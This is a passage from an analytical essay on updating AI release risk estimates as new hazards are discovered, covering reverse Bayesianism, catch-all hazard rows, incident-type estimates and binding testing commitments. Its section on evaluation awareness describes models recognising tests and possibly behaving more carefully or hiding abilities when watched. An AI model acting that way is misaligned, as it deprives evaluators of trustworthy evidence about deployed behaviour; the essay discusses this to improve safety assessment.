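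This restriction would stop a company from using a discovery about accidents to change how likely misuse is relative to a good release. But the restriction almost disappears in what Piermont calls a paradigm shift, when the evidence cuts across every old possibility, so that none of them lies wholly inside what the person has learned. The old probabilities then put no limit on the new ones, except that anything with zero probability must stay at zero.

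### Doubting the old figures as a whole

A discovery can be informative simply because it happened. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) gives the example of an observer who thinks they understand a situation fully, sees another person acting strangely, and concludes that the person is irrational. When the observer becomes aware of something they had missed, it seems more likely that the other person had good reasons. In the paper's model, people can consider states of the world that contain "shadow propositions", placeholders for things they cannot yet name. A discovery fills a placeholder and eliminates the states that had too few of them, including any with none, in which the observer was missing nothing.

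The company might have dismissed a rival as overcautious for withholding a similar model and warning that accidents are as likely as misuse. When the company discovers the third hazard, it has reason to think the rival saw something the company had missed. The rival's warning about accidents then deserves more weight too, even though the third hazard has nothing to do with accidents.

*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper 2025) shows how a small doubt about the old odds can overturn them after a discovery. Suppose you are 90% confident that two possibilities are equally likely and 10% confident that the odds are 2:1. You act on the most probable view, so you treat them as equally likely. A discovery then splits both possibilities. The new detail can be added to the equal-odds view in ten ways, each with a probability of 9%, but to the 2:1 view in only one way, which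 keeps the full 10%. That version is now the most probable, so you switch to 2:1, even though every version keeps the odds of the view it came from. If there are enough ways to add the detail to the equal-odds view, any initial doubt, however small, can lead to this switch.

This is a weak argument for changing the company's odds. The switch happens because you act on one view and ignore the rest, and because one view splits more finely than the other. If you averaged over all the views, the odds would not move. The argument is more useful as a warning to boards that pick a "central scenario" and discard the others. Schipper also wants to keep the rule. He expects economists to find more uses for it, but thinks it suits ordinary discoveries better than ones that transform a person's outlook.

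Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, asks whether the new probabilities need to be related to the old ones at all. He applies six arguments for conditionalisation to awareness growth and gets conflicting answers, although the arguments all agree about how to respond to evidence.

Two of the arguments are based on choosing the updating plan with the best expected results. Your current probabilities do not cover the ways your awareness might grow, so you cannot calculate those results, and any response is allowed. Under two others, your current probability must be a weighted average of the ones you might move to. The company could then raise its probability of misuse from 7% to 12% after one discovery if it planned to cut it to 2% after another. Since it can always invent a balancing plan for a discovery it never makes, this requirement rules out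 very little. Under the remaining two, you judge the new probabilities directly by the old ones. This rules out any change to the old entries after a refinement, but it cannot be done after an expansion, because the old possibilities no longer cover everything.

Pettigrew thinks that even the strict verdict on refinement applies only while your old probabilities keep their "normative authority" for you. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and assign a probability of one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, which raises "liberal" from a third to a half, because you would have started with those probabilities if you had known about all four. Your beliefs about the number of white rhinos in the wild would not change.

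The example only supports a company reconsidering probabilities that it got by dividing evenly over a list. Otherwise, a safety team could make any hazard look more likely by listing more varieties of it. But the reasoning behind the example applies more widely, and it helps with a discovery that AI evaluators have had to face.

### When models can recognise a test

Developers rely on tests to estimate how a model will behave once people are using it. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked during a test that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to see whether it was paying attention. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) has since measured how well 12 models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged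 from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or hide an ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because the model so often said it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

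However, recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

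Suppose the company set its odds before it thought of any of this. It estimated misuse from records of how people had used earlier models, but its estimate of accidents relied on a test in which the model did nothing harmful. Before the test, it weighted a good release, misuse and an accident at 90:7:9. It assumed that a model would pass with probability 0.9 if its release would go well or end in misuse, and 0.3 if its release would cause an accident. Multiplying each weight by the probability of a pass gives the weights after the test. All these numbers are invented.

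| Outcome | Weight before the test | Chance of a pass, as first assumed | Weight after the test | Chance of a pass, reassessed | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The release goes well | 90 | 0.9 | 81 | 0.9 | 81 |
| Someone misuses the model | 7 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| The model causes an accident | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Odds of misuse to accident | 7:9 | | 7:3 | | 7:6 |

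After the test, the weights for a good release, misuse and an accident, rescaled to add up to one, are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The company now realises that an accident-prone model might recognise the test and behave carefully because of it. If the company gives this a probability of one half, and a model that recognises the test passes as often as a safe one, an accident-prone model passes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The pass is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the company had thought, and the odds of misuse to accident should be 7:6 instead of 7:3. The odds of a good release to misuse stay at 90:7 because the test doesn't distinguish between them.

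With the corrected weights, the probabilities are about 0.874, 0.068 and 0.058, and the expected value of releasing falls from 3.1 to about 0.7. If the company must also assign a probability δ to the third hazard, the break-even δ drops from 0.6% to about 0.14%. A company that kept the old odds and set δ at 0.3% would release the model when it should hold it back.

The result depends heavily on the figure of one half, which is the chance that an accident-prone model both recognises the test and behaves better as a result. Li and colleagues measured only recognition. If such models recognise the test 80% of the time but change their behaviour in only a quarter of those cases, the figure is 0.2 and the odds are 7:4.2. If the figure is above about 0.65, the company should hold the model back even without a third hazard. If the misuse estimate had also relied on tests, such as whether the model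 refuses dangerous requests, it would need the same correction, and the odds could move either way.

Keeping the old odds is a mistake here because the discovery changes what the company's existing test result means. Keeping the odds only among the surviving possibilities doesn't help, since the discovery eliminates none of them. Extended Bayesianism would allow the correction but could not determine its size, because models that recognise tests could be present in every row. The calculation follows a procedure that Pettigrew suggests for old probabilities that can no longer be relied on. It starts from the probabilities held before the evidence, adds the new possibility, and then updates on the evidence again.

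### Which old estimates to reopen

According to Pettigrew, people tend to stop relying on their old probabilities when they realise that they would have reached different ones had they known of the new possibility from the start. He is describing how people react, and denies that any norm governs when this should happen. A regulator does need a norm, because otherwise a company could keep or discard its old figures as it pleased. One norm based on his description, though it goes further than he does, would be to keep the old odds between two entries on the list of hazards only if the evidence behind those odds would have been the same, and would have counted for as much, had the new hazard been on the list.

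To apply the test, a company looks up the evidence behind each entry's figure and asks whether a team that had known about the new hazard would have collected that evidence in the same way and drawn the same conclusion from it. If so, the entry keeps its odds relative to the others that pass, and their probabilities all shrink by the same factor to make room for δ. If not, the company goes back to the estimate it had before that evidence and weighs the evidence again.

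In subliminal learning, for instance, a preference can pass between models through data that looks harmless. Its discovery would be a reason to recheck an estimate of accidents that relied on screening the training data for harmful content, but not an estimate of misuse based on police reports. The discovery that chatbots might worsen delusions would be a reason to recheck any estimate that treated long, agreeable conversations as a sign that users were doing well.

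As under Karni and Vierø's rule, a gap in the register alone doesn't justify changing the figure for misuse. A discovery can now justify reconsidering that figure without new evidence about misuse, but only if someone can name a piece of old evidence that the discovery weakens or strengthens. People may still disagree about what a better-informed team would have concluded, and the likelihoods in a recalculation will often be guesses. But they will be arguing about a particular test or record, and an auditor can check whether the figure depended on it.

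Besides a likelihood and a severity for each hazard, the register needs to record the evidence behind those figures and the estimate that preceded that evidence. Without this record, nobody can show that a discovery leaves a figure unchanged, and the company has to estimate it again.

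## Setting probability aside for hazards that cannot yet be named

The company's register now has four rows, and their probabilities again add up to one. They also added up to one before the third hazard was discovered, when the list was incomplete. The company could allow for further surprises by adding a catch-all row for "something not on this list". That row needs a probability and a cost like any other, and theorists disagree about whether anyone can supply them.

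### Betting on something nobody can describe

Karni and Vierø's original theory describes someone who may be surprised many times, yet believes after each surprise that nothing is left to discover. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) treats this as a special case in which the person gives further discoveries a probability of zero. To cover people who think further discoveries are possible, the paper adds a consequence, x₀, meaning "none of the above". Two acts and two ordinary consequences then give nine states instead of four. In each of the five extra states, at least one act leads to something the person cannot yet describe.

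Karni and Vierø infer the probability of x₀ from choices. Suppose a company can either bet that a hazard outside its register will appear within a year or enter a lottery that pays the same prize with a known chance. If the company is indifferent between the two when the lottery's chance is 5%, its catch-all has a probability of 5%. The prize is something familiar, such as money. Everyone will know at the end of the year who has won, which Karni and Vierø require because a preference between bets that nobody could settle would be meaningless.

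The utility someone assigns to an unknown consequence, x₀, is harder to infer, because no option can deliver x₀ in states where nothing unknown turns up. Karni and Vierø therefore consider options that deliver x₀, whatever it proves to be, only in the states where something unknown does turn up. A person's ranking of these options against familiar outcomes determines a utility for x₀, as long as the ranking doesn't depend on what would have happened in the other states. A low utility indicates fear of the unknown, and a high one indicates excitement.

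Some acts can carry more of this risk than others. In their example, a traveller from Spain to India believes that taking the familiar route around the Cape of Good Hope can only end in reaching India or sinking. Sailing west might have some other outcome. The company faces a similar choice if it thinks that releasing the model could cause an unlisted harm and holding it back could not.

Suppose the company had added a catch-all row with a probability of 2% to its original three. The original rows would then contribute 0.98 × 3.1, or about 3.04, and releasing would be worthwhile as long as the average loss from an unlisted hazard was below about 152. A board that cannot put a figure on that loss may still be able to judge whether it is likely to exceed 152.

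The company also has to decide what happens to the catch-all after a discovery. Say that it stood at 5% and that the newly found hazard gets a δ of 2%. Karni and Vierø allow the person's "sense of ignorance" to shrink, stay the same or grow:

| | Before | Ignorance shrinks | Ignorance stays the same | Ignorance grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three old rows together | 95% | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| The new hazard | none | 2% | 2% | 2% |
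| The catch-all | 5% | 3% | 5% | 8% |

The odds among the old rows are the same in every column. The theory allows a discovery to either reduce or increase ignorance. When explorers found a new region of the Earth, fewer regions were left to find, but the discovery of the structure of DNA settled some questions and opened many more. A hazard that appears after a capability jump seems closer to the DNA case, because the ability that produced one unlisted harm may well produce others. In that case the company shouldn't take all of the new row's probability from the catch-all, although it could if it were only splitting "something else" in de Canson's way.

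### Whether the entry means anything

In its widest sense, a catch-all stands for every way the world might be that is not on the list. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can have all of these in mind. To subtract the listed possibilities from all the possibilities, you would need some grasp of the full set, and you don't have one.

They don't object to a catch-all just for being vague. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without thinking of swooping magpies. They also consider a defence in which the catch-all belongs to an outside analyst, who gives it a probability of zero on the person's behalf. They reply that this shows how the person's reasoning looks to someone wiser, but their question is how the person should reason.

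Steele and Stefánsson therefore leave the catch-all out of their general model, which has to cover people who don't suspect that they are missing anything. For people who do suspect this, they accept a narrower "subjective catch-all", which covers possibilities that the person thinks they may have left out and might later be able to specify. In one of their examples, a policymaker is considering solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. She might favour it under every contingency she can describe and still reject it overall. If her preferences are consistent, she must be treating the catch-all as bad enough, and likely enough, to outweigh the rest.

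By wording the row narrowly, a company can meet both the worry about meaning and Karni and Vierø's demand for bets that someone can settle. The row might read "a harm from this model, within a year of release, that two reviewers working separately cannot place in any row of today's register". This wording applies their conditions, but neither pair proposed it. The row would also cover hazards that outsiders had described but the company had overlooked. Karni and Vierø note that their method works for neglected possibilities as well as unimaginable ones.

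The objection about cost still applies after this rewording. The philosopher Laurie Paul doubts that people can evaluate an experience unlike any they have had, and thinks they can weigh only the value of discovery itself. On Steele and Stefánsson's reading, Karni and Vierø similarly treat the utility of a catch-all as a measure of how much someone likes being surprised. That would be a poor basis for a safety decision, because a board that liked surprises would release more models. Steele and Stefánsson think people can do better by looking at how earlier surprises turned out. If the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have mostly been harmful, a policymaker has grounds for giving the catch-all a negative value. The company can at least use past surprises to estimate a range of losses and compare it with its break-even figure of 152.

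They also propose a rule, Awareness Reflection, for setting the probability. Your probability for something now should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have once you are aware of more, provided that nothing else, such as a mind-altering drug, will affect your judgement. Suppose you give sun and cloud 40% each and leave 20% for weather you haven't thought of. If you expect to give that remainder 30% once you know what it contains, you should give it 30% now. Otherwise a bookmaker could offer you a series of bets that you would accept but that would together guarantee you a loss.

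A company can use this rule to check its catch-all. Suppose the catch-all row is set at 1%, but at each annual review the company has assigned about 4% to hazards that were missing from the previous register. If it expects to do the same at the next review, it should raise the row to 4% now.

### Estimating the chance of a new type of incident

A company with a log of incidents has evidence beyond its own attitudes for estimating how likely the next incident is to be of a type that nobody has seen. In an invented example, reviewers have sorted a log of 40 incidents into 12 types. Six of the types occurred once each, and the other six account for the remaining 34 incidents.

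Biologists ask the same question about species, and Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, connects their methods to the theory of growing awareness. In the simplest version, you imagine an urn that starts with only a black ball, whose weight is θ. Whenever you draw the black ball, you have met something new, so you put it back together with a ball of a new colour. Whenever you draw a coloured ball, you put it back with another of the same colour. Coloured balls have a weight of one, so after n draws they weigh n in total, and the chance that the next draw is new is

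θ / (θ + n).

With θ = 2 and n = 40, the probability is 2/42, or about 5%. θ reflects how much variety you expected before you had any data. Setting it to 2 means you expected a two-thirds chance that the second incident would differ in type from the first.

The Good–Turing estimate needs no θ. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of incidents, which here gives 6/40, or 15%. This is the chance that an incident picked at random from the log has a type that none of the other 39 share, and so would have been a new type if it had happened last.

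The two figures differ by a factor of three, and the higher one fits the log better. If θ were 2, we would expect about two types to appear exactly once in 40 incidents, and the chance of six or more would be about 2%. A θ of 5 would fit the 12 types better and would raise the first estimate to 5/45, or 11%.

Schipper's more general formula has a second parameter, α, which lets past surprises raise the chance of future ones. With k types seen so far, the chance of a new one is

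(αk + θ) / (n + θ).

At α = 0 this is the simple rule, under which a new type of incident slightly lowers the estimated chance of another new type, from 2/42 to 2/43. At α = 0.5 the estimate for the invented log is 8/42, or 19%, and one more new type raises it to 8.5/43, or nearly 20%. In Karni and Vierø's terms, ignorance shrinks at α = 0 and grows at α = 0.5. Schipper shows that both versions keep the old odds when a new type appears, so a company can use them alongside the reverse Bayesian rule.

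All these estimates depend on how reviewers sort the incidents. If they had put two of the six unusual incidents under common types, the Good–Turing estimate would have been 10%. It would have been zero if they had sorted everything into "misuse" and "accident", and 100% if they had treated every incident as unique. A company can lower its estimate by using broad categories, so someone outside the company should set the categories before the incidents come in.

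Even a sound estimate gives only the chance that an incident, if one occurs, will be of a new type, not the probability of catastrophe. Most new types may be as harmless as the "SolidGoldMagikarp" replies. To get from 15% to a δ for a loss of 500, the company also needs to know how often releases lead to incidents and how many new types are that severe. Suppose there is one incident for every two releases. If one new type in a hundred is catastrophic, δ is 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.01, or about 0.08%, and the company can release. If one in ten is, δ is 0.75%, which is above the 0.6% break-even point. The company can hardly tell from its log which is right, because even if one type in ten were catastrophic, there would be a 28% chance that none of the first 12 was.

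The estimates also assume that the future resembles the past. Schipper's rules require each draw to happen in a similar way, so that the order of the results carries no information. For example, a surprise followed by a repeat must be as likely as the reverse. A jump in capability breaks this assumption. If the 40 incidents involved chatbots and the next model can operate a computer by itself, the new model's incidents are not draws from the same process.

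The company could discount the old log. If it thinks an incident with the old model is only a quarter as informative about the new one, its 40 incidents count as 10, and the first estimate rises from 5% to 2/12, or 17%. But the discount is a guess, because the number of past incidents doesn't show how large it should be. The figures are therefore most useful between capability jumps, when a rising share of new types can be a sign that the company's register is going out of date.

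### Writing the disasters before pricing them

Another approach is to make the catch-all smaller by imagining some of the hazards it covers. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and another estimate how likely and costly each would be.

Their model is an exercise under the United States' Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in which insurers imagined a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137, and the speed and direction of the wind. No such attack had ever happened, but the scenario was specific enough for insurers to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

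In the AI version, an agency writes a scenario and sends it to a group of underwriters, whose job is to price risks. The underwriters estimate the scenario's probability and losses, and also track real incidents. The agency combines both kinds of estimate, publishes the result with the scenario, and starts on the next one. The agency could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers and the underwriters to stay independent of each other.

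Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each round of scenario writing moves something from the third group to the second. Suppose a scenario would happen once in 200 years and cost 500, for an expected cost of 2.5 a year. An analyst who never writes scenarios has a probability π of having thought of it anyway. On average, that analyst underestimates the yearly cost by (1 − π) × 2.5, or 1.5 if π is 0.4. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that scenario writing helps most in the early rounds if analysts who don't use it gradually get better at noticing such risks.

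This calculation assumes the underwriters' estimates are right on average, although nobody can check them until the disaster happens. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors, which make the estimates less precise without biasing them. A vivid story could also push every estimate upward, much as giving a new colour its own line did in Becker's urn experiment. Carpenter and colleagues also consider exaggerated estimates, which could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason.

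The method also does not estimate the risk from hazards that no one has imagined. In a footnote, Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate that risk. A company that adopts the method should therefore keep its catch-all for unnamed hazards and not automatically reduce it each time a scenario gets its own row.

### Precaution without a number

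Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, argue that a decision maker can act sensibly without giving the catch-all a probability. People who have been surprised before have good reason to believe they are still missing something. But Grant and Quiggin think this reasoning doesn't yield a well-defined probability, so the expected benefit of caution cannot be calculated in advance. They treat the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb that limits which options a decision maker may consider. The decision maker then maximises expected value among those options.

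The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in 2003 that the precautionary principle, taken seriously, forbids everything, because every course of action carries some risk, including regulation and doing nothing. Grant and Quiggin reply that the principle applies only where there is a secure option, meaning one that is not open to unpleasant surprises. In those cases, their strong version of the principle rules out every option that is open to such surprises.

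They find this version too cautious because it rules out even studying the hazard. A study costs money, and if it uncovers a danger that stops the project, whoever paid for it is worse off than if they had done nothing. Their modified version permits a risky option if it includes a fallback that limits the loss. The option's value, minus the cost of the fallback, must exceed the largest loss a surprise could still cause. They prove that, under these conditions, the modified version does better on average than the strong one whenever an unpleasant surprise is less likely than not.

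The release decision, again with invented numbers, shows how much a fallback can matter. A full release is worth 3.1 on the listed outcomes. Suppose the company could instead start with a few customers and monitor them closely, which would reduce the value to 2.1. If it had to withdraw the model after a surprise, the total loss would be at most 2. The staged release passes the test because 2.1 is more than 2. If q is the chance of a surprise, its expected value is at least 2.1(1 − q) − 2q, which is positive for any q below about 51%. A full release with a possible loss of 500 is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below 0.6%. The staged release is worthwhile whether the chance of a surprise is 1% or 10%, so the company can choose it without knowing which is right.

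Sunstein's objection still applies where no option is safe. If holding a model back would lead a competitor to release a more dangerous one, as in state 3 of the earlier example, the company has no safe choice and the principle gives it no guidance. A regulator who can hold back every developer is closer to having a safe choice, though people may still lose out by waiting for the benefits.

In Grant and Quiggin's model, a developer keeps the benefits of a project while society bears the damage. If the regulator approves projects by default, the developer has no reason to pay for a study, which could only reveal grounds for refusal. If the regulator rejects any project that lacks a study, the developer will pay for one as long as approval is worth enough. The precautionary principle therefore puts the burden of proof on developers, which leads them to look for hazards that the regulator could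 not have named.

This conflicts with Steele and Stefánsson's view that caution can be part of expected value, through a catch-all assigned a large enough loss. A register can use both approaches at different times. Between capability jumps, a company can estimate a probability from incident counts and past reviews. Just after a jump, when those records are least reliable, requiring a fallback is safer.

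### What the reserve pays for

A catch-all row can affect the company's decisions most directly by acting as a safety margin. Suppose the company gives the row a probability of 1% and a loss of 200, which subtracts 2 from the value of releasing. The original release still goes ahead, because its value is 0.99 × 3.1 − 2, or about +1.1. But the company's estimate fell from 3.1 to 0.7 once it realised that an accident-prone model might recognise a test. With the catch-all included, that lower estimate becomes 0.99 × 0.7 − 2, or about −1.3, so the release no longer goes ahead. A company can build the same margin into a capability threshold by setting it well below the level at which the listed hazards become serious.

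The row also needs an owner and a response, like every other entry. The natural response is monitoring that doesn't depend on a listed cause. A filter for questions about toxins will detect only that kind of misuse, so the owner can also watch for harm itself, through users' complaints, reports from doctors and unexplained changes in how people use the model. Staff also need a way to record an incident that fits no category. If the form makes them choose "misuse" or "accident", the log will contain no new types of hazard, and the estimated chance of another will fall towards zero.

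Monitoring is useful only if the company can still act on what it finds, so some of the reserve should go towards keeping releases reversible. The company can begin with a small group of users, keep the previous model running so that customers can return to it, and expand access only after a period without surprises. It cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) once it has published them. Withdrawal also doesn't help much against a harm that spreads or does its damage before anyone notices. In those cases the loss is no longer capped at 2, the staged release fails Grant and Quiggin's test, and the company again needs a probability that it cannot estimate well.

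## When a promise made before the discovery should still bind

A discovery may change the beliefs on which a company based its promises. Suppose a company has publicly committed to ten weeks of safety testing before every release, because it expected to be tempted to cut testing short once it had a finished model and a rival was about to launch. Then it discovers the third hazard. Ten weeks may now be too few, or some of the tests may turn out to reveal very little. A promise the company can drop whenever circumstances change gives no protection against temptation, but one it can never drop commits it to a plan it made before it knew about the hazard.

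### Binding a later self that knows more

In Steele and Stefánsson's weather example, you are choosing between going to the beach and staying at home, and you suspect there is some kind of weather you haven't thought of. They argue that if you predict you will prefer to stay at home once you know what it is, you should not prefer the beach now. This principle extends Awareness Reflection from probabilities to preferences, and it applies only if nothing will change except that your awareness grows.

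Someone who broke this rule would be willing to pay to remove the option of staying at home later, and so to act on less information. Steele and Stefánsson think this is irrational, but they don't object to every attempt to bind oneself. A father exhausted by small children might have a vasectomy so that he can't give in to a later wish for another child. This can be sensible, because he remembers the sleepless nights more vividly now than he will in ten years.

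By the same reasoning, a company can sensibly bind itself if it expects to know the same facts later but feel more pressure to release. It has much less reason to do so if it expects to know about more hazards. Steele and Stefánsson make an exception to deferring to later, better-informed judgement when an experience changes fundamental values. They think planetary-scale geoengineering might change the global community's values in this way. A corporate example might be a lab that, since making its promise, has taken on investors who want quick releases. Its later judgement may not deserve deference even if it knows about more hazards.

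Better knowledge usually comes with a stronger temptation to break the promise. The company that discovers the third hazard knows more than it did when it made the promise, but it also has a model to sell, which makes it less trustworthy.

### Judging an old promise by what one should have known

Decision theorists call an agent "updateless" if it chooses a plan from an early standpoint and keeps to it even when later information makes another action look better. This can benefit the agent when others predict its behaviour and respond to it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what such an agent should do when it becomes aware of something its plan left out. They worry that advanced AI systems might rush to commit before thinking of everything relevant.

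Their example is the game of Chicken. Alice is driving towards another driver, who moves first but can predict what she will do. She scores 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Alice commits to never swerving, expecting the other driver to foresee this and swerve, but the other driver keeps going. It now occurs to Alice for the first time that the driver might be crazy and would keep going whatever she did.

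A "closed-minded" Alice ignores this thought and keeps her commitment. An "open-minded" Alice asks what she should have committed to at the start if she had thought of crazy drivers. Suppose she should have given them a probability of p. Never swerving would then have been worth −10p, because she would crash only into the crazy ones. A plan to swerve whenever the other driver keeps going would have been worth −1. She should therefore swerve now if p is above 1/10 and keep her commitment if it is below.

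This is stricter than asking what would be best now. The other driver has already refused to swerve, so if Alice considered only what would be best from here on, she would always swerve, however rare crazy drivers were. Likewise, the company should ask what it would have promised if the third hazard had been on its original list, not what it would like to do now that a rival is about to launch. That way, it corrects for its earlier ignorance without giving in to the temptation the promise was meant to guard against.

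But other people can exploit open-mindedness. A sane driver who knows how Alice thinks can keep going to make her worry about crazy drivers and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the plan it now thinks it should have made and be safe from this manipulation. They would rather accept some exploitation. They also leave open how Alice should choose p, on which her decision depends.

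A company faces a similar danger when a product team dislikes the ten weeks of testing, because the team has a reason to look for discoveries that make the tests seem obsolete and to propose a convenient p. Someone has to check whether the company is being honest about what it should have promised.

### What a rule costs and what discretion costs

Economists study this problem as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. One party knows what the situation requires but is biased, and the other sets the rules without knowing the details. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) mentions a simple version in which each party's loss grows with the square of the distance between the level chosen and the level that party wants.

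Suppose every model has an ideal amount of testing, which only the company knows, and the company always wants b weeks less. If the company has full discretion, it always tests b weeks less than the ideal, and the loss to the public is b². If a rule fixes the number of weeks, the company's bias no longer matters, but the ideal still varies from model to model. The average loss is σ², the average squared distance between the ideal and the rule. The rule should stand as long as b² is greater than σ². Halac and Yared don't state the comparison in this form, but it follows from their quadratic example.

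In an example with invented figures, b = 2, so the loss from discretion is 4. Before the discovery, the ideal testing time is equally likely to be anywhere from 8.3 to 11.7 weeks. This makes σ² equal to 1 for a ten-week rule, so the rule is clearly better. After the discovery, some models need much longer testing, while others need less because some of the old tests proved pointless. If the ideal now ranges from 4.8 to 15.2 weeks, σ² rises to 9 and discretion is better than the old rule.

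However, a σ² of 9 does not always justify discretion. It would also be 9 if the discovery had moved the whole range up, to between 11.1 and 14.6 weeks. In that case the company would need a new rule, because most of the loss would come from the old one being about 2.8 weeks too low, and a rule of 12.8 weeks would reduce the loss to 1. Discretion is attractive only if the discovery has made the company's needs harder to predict.

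The discovery may also increase the bias. If tests for the third hazard are so expensive that the company now wants to skip more than three weeks of testing, then b² is above 9 and even the outdated rule is better than discretion. Outsiders can't observe b or σ² directly. The company knows more about both, but it gains by exaggerating how much its circumstances have changed.

### Floors and escape clauses

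Some options are better than either a fixed rule or full discretion. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) considers a person who expects to be tempted to spend too much but may also have good reasons to spend. If outsiders could verify those reasons, the person could write them into a binding plan, and there would be no trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Since only the person knows them, the plan has to leave some freedom. Amador and colleagues conclude that the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings.

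They reason that at some point the person wants to spend more than any genuine need could justify. Freedom to spend beyond that point only lets the person give in to temptation, so the plan loses nothing by removing it. The best savings minimum is somewhat stricter than this, so it also constrains a few people with extreme but genuine needs. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be.

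Amador and colleagues show that a minimum alone is the best plan only if the likelihood of different needs doesn't fall too steeply as the needs grow. Otherwise, it can help to forbid some options in the middle too. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of their results by showing that the best plan may also include "money burning", deliberately wasting resources to make a tempting choice less attractive.

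In the testing example, a floor would require a minimum number of weeks and let the company test for longer. A floor is never worse than a fixed rule at the same level, because the company will exceed it only when the ideal is higher still. After the discovery, the best floor is 6.8 weeks, which is two weeks more than the shortest testing any model could need, and the average loss is about 3.

| Arrangement after the discovery | Average loss |
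|---|---|
| Fixed rule of 10 weeks | 9.0 |
| Floor left at 10 weeks | 6.0 |
| Full discretion | 4.0 |
| Floor lowered to 6.8 weeks | 3.0 |
| Floor of 14.2 weeks, with reviews that cost 1 each | 0.9 |

In this example, keeping the old floor is worse than having no rule, so someone should lower it. The company will readily say so, but it would want a lower floor even if the discovery had changed nothing.

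Halac and Yared's solution is to let the regulator verify the company's claim, at a cost. They show that if the cost is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. Their biased party wants to spend too much, so their threshold is a cap. For testing, the threshold becomes a floor, and a company can go below it only if a reviewer confirms that the model needs less. If a review costs 1, in the same units as the losses, the best floor in the example is 14.2 weeks, with reviews for models that need at least a week less than that. The average loss, including review costs, is then about 0.9.

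The floor can be so high because companies with a good case can escape it. In this example, the escape clause is worth having as long as a review costs less than b², which is 4 here. But reviewers would have to examine about four models in five, so a regulator with few experts could not run it. Halac and Yared also assume in their main analysis that a review always finds the truth. When a hazard was discovered only a few weeks ago, outside reviewers may understand it no better than the company does. It would then be safer to keep the floor where it is, unless waiting is dangerous.

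Governments already use such arrangements. World Trade Organization members may set any tariff below an agreed cap, but must show that special circumstances exist before exceeding it (Beshkar and Bond, *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, 2017). Germany's fiscal rule once allowed extra borrowing after a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since 2010, according to Halac and Yared, it has required a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control. Parliament must approve both the exception and a plan for paying down the extra debt. According to *Contracting with Escape Clauses* (2023), escape clauses in trade and fiscal policy allow a temporary deviation, whereas those in some other contracts end the agreement permanently. A company allowed to test less could similarly be required to return to the old minimum on a set date unless it applies again.

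### Tighten alone, loosen with permission

These results suggest that when a discovery has made a promise outdated, the company should be allowed to tighten the promise at once on its own judgement, but to loosen it only after an independent review. None of these economists proposes this rule for AI, and the rule depends on the company being biased towards less caution.

If companies are biased toward shorter testing, a company that decides to test for longer is acting against its own interest, which makes its decision believable. When it decides to test for less time, outsiders can't tell whether it is responding to the discovery or to a rival's launch. Waiting for permission also carries different risks in the two cases. A company that has to wait a month to drop a useless test loses a month of sales, but one that has to wait a month to add a necessary test might release a dangerous model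 in the meantime.

A company that is free to tighten its rules is still biased. With b = 2 and a floor of ten weeks, it will do extra testing only if a model needs more than twelve weeks, and will still stop two weeks short of what the model needs. A regulator therefore has to raise the floor when it learns of a hazard that requires more testing. A company can also benefit from tightening some rules. For example, it might cite a new hazard to stop a competitor from using its model, so a reviewer should examine that kind of change too.

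The rule needs a reviewer the company cannot overrule. American nuclear operators need their regulator's approval to amend their licences, but AI companies can rewrite their voluntary policies themselves, as Anthropic did in 2026.

A serious objection is that minimum testing requirements for old hazards can take effort away from the new one. Suppose the company's testers can do twelve weeks of work before the release, and the promise reserves ten of them for misuse and accidents, leaving two for the new hazard. If each extra week on the new hazard would reduce the expected loss by 0.5, and each week taken from the old tests would add only 0.1, moving four weeks would reduce it by 1.6 overall. But the move would count as loosening the old promise, so the company would have to wait for a review before making the release safer.

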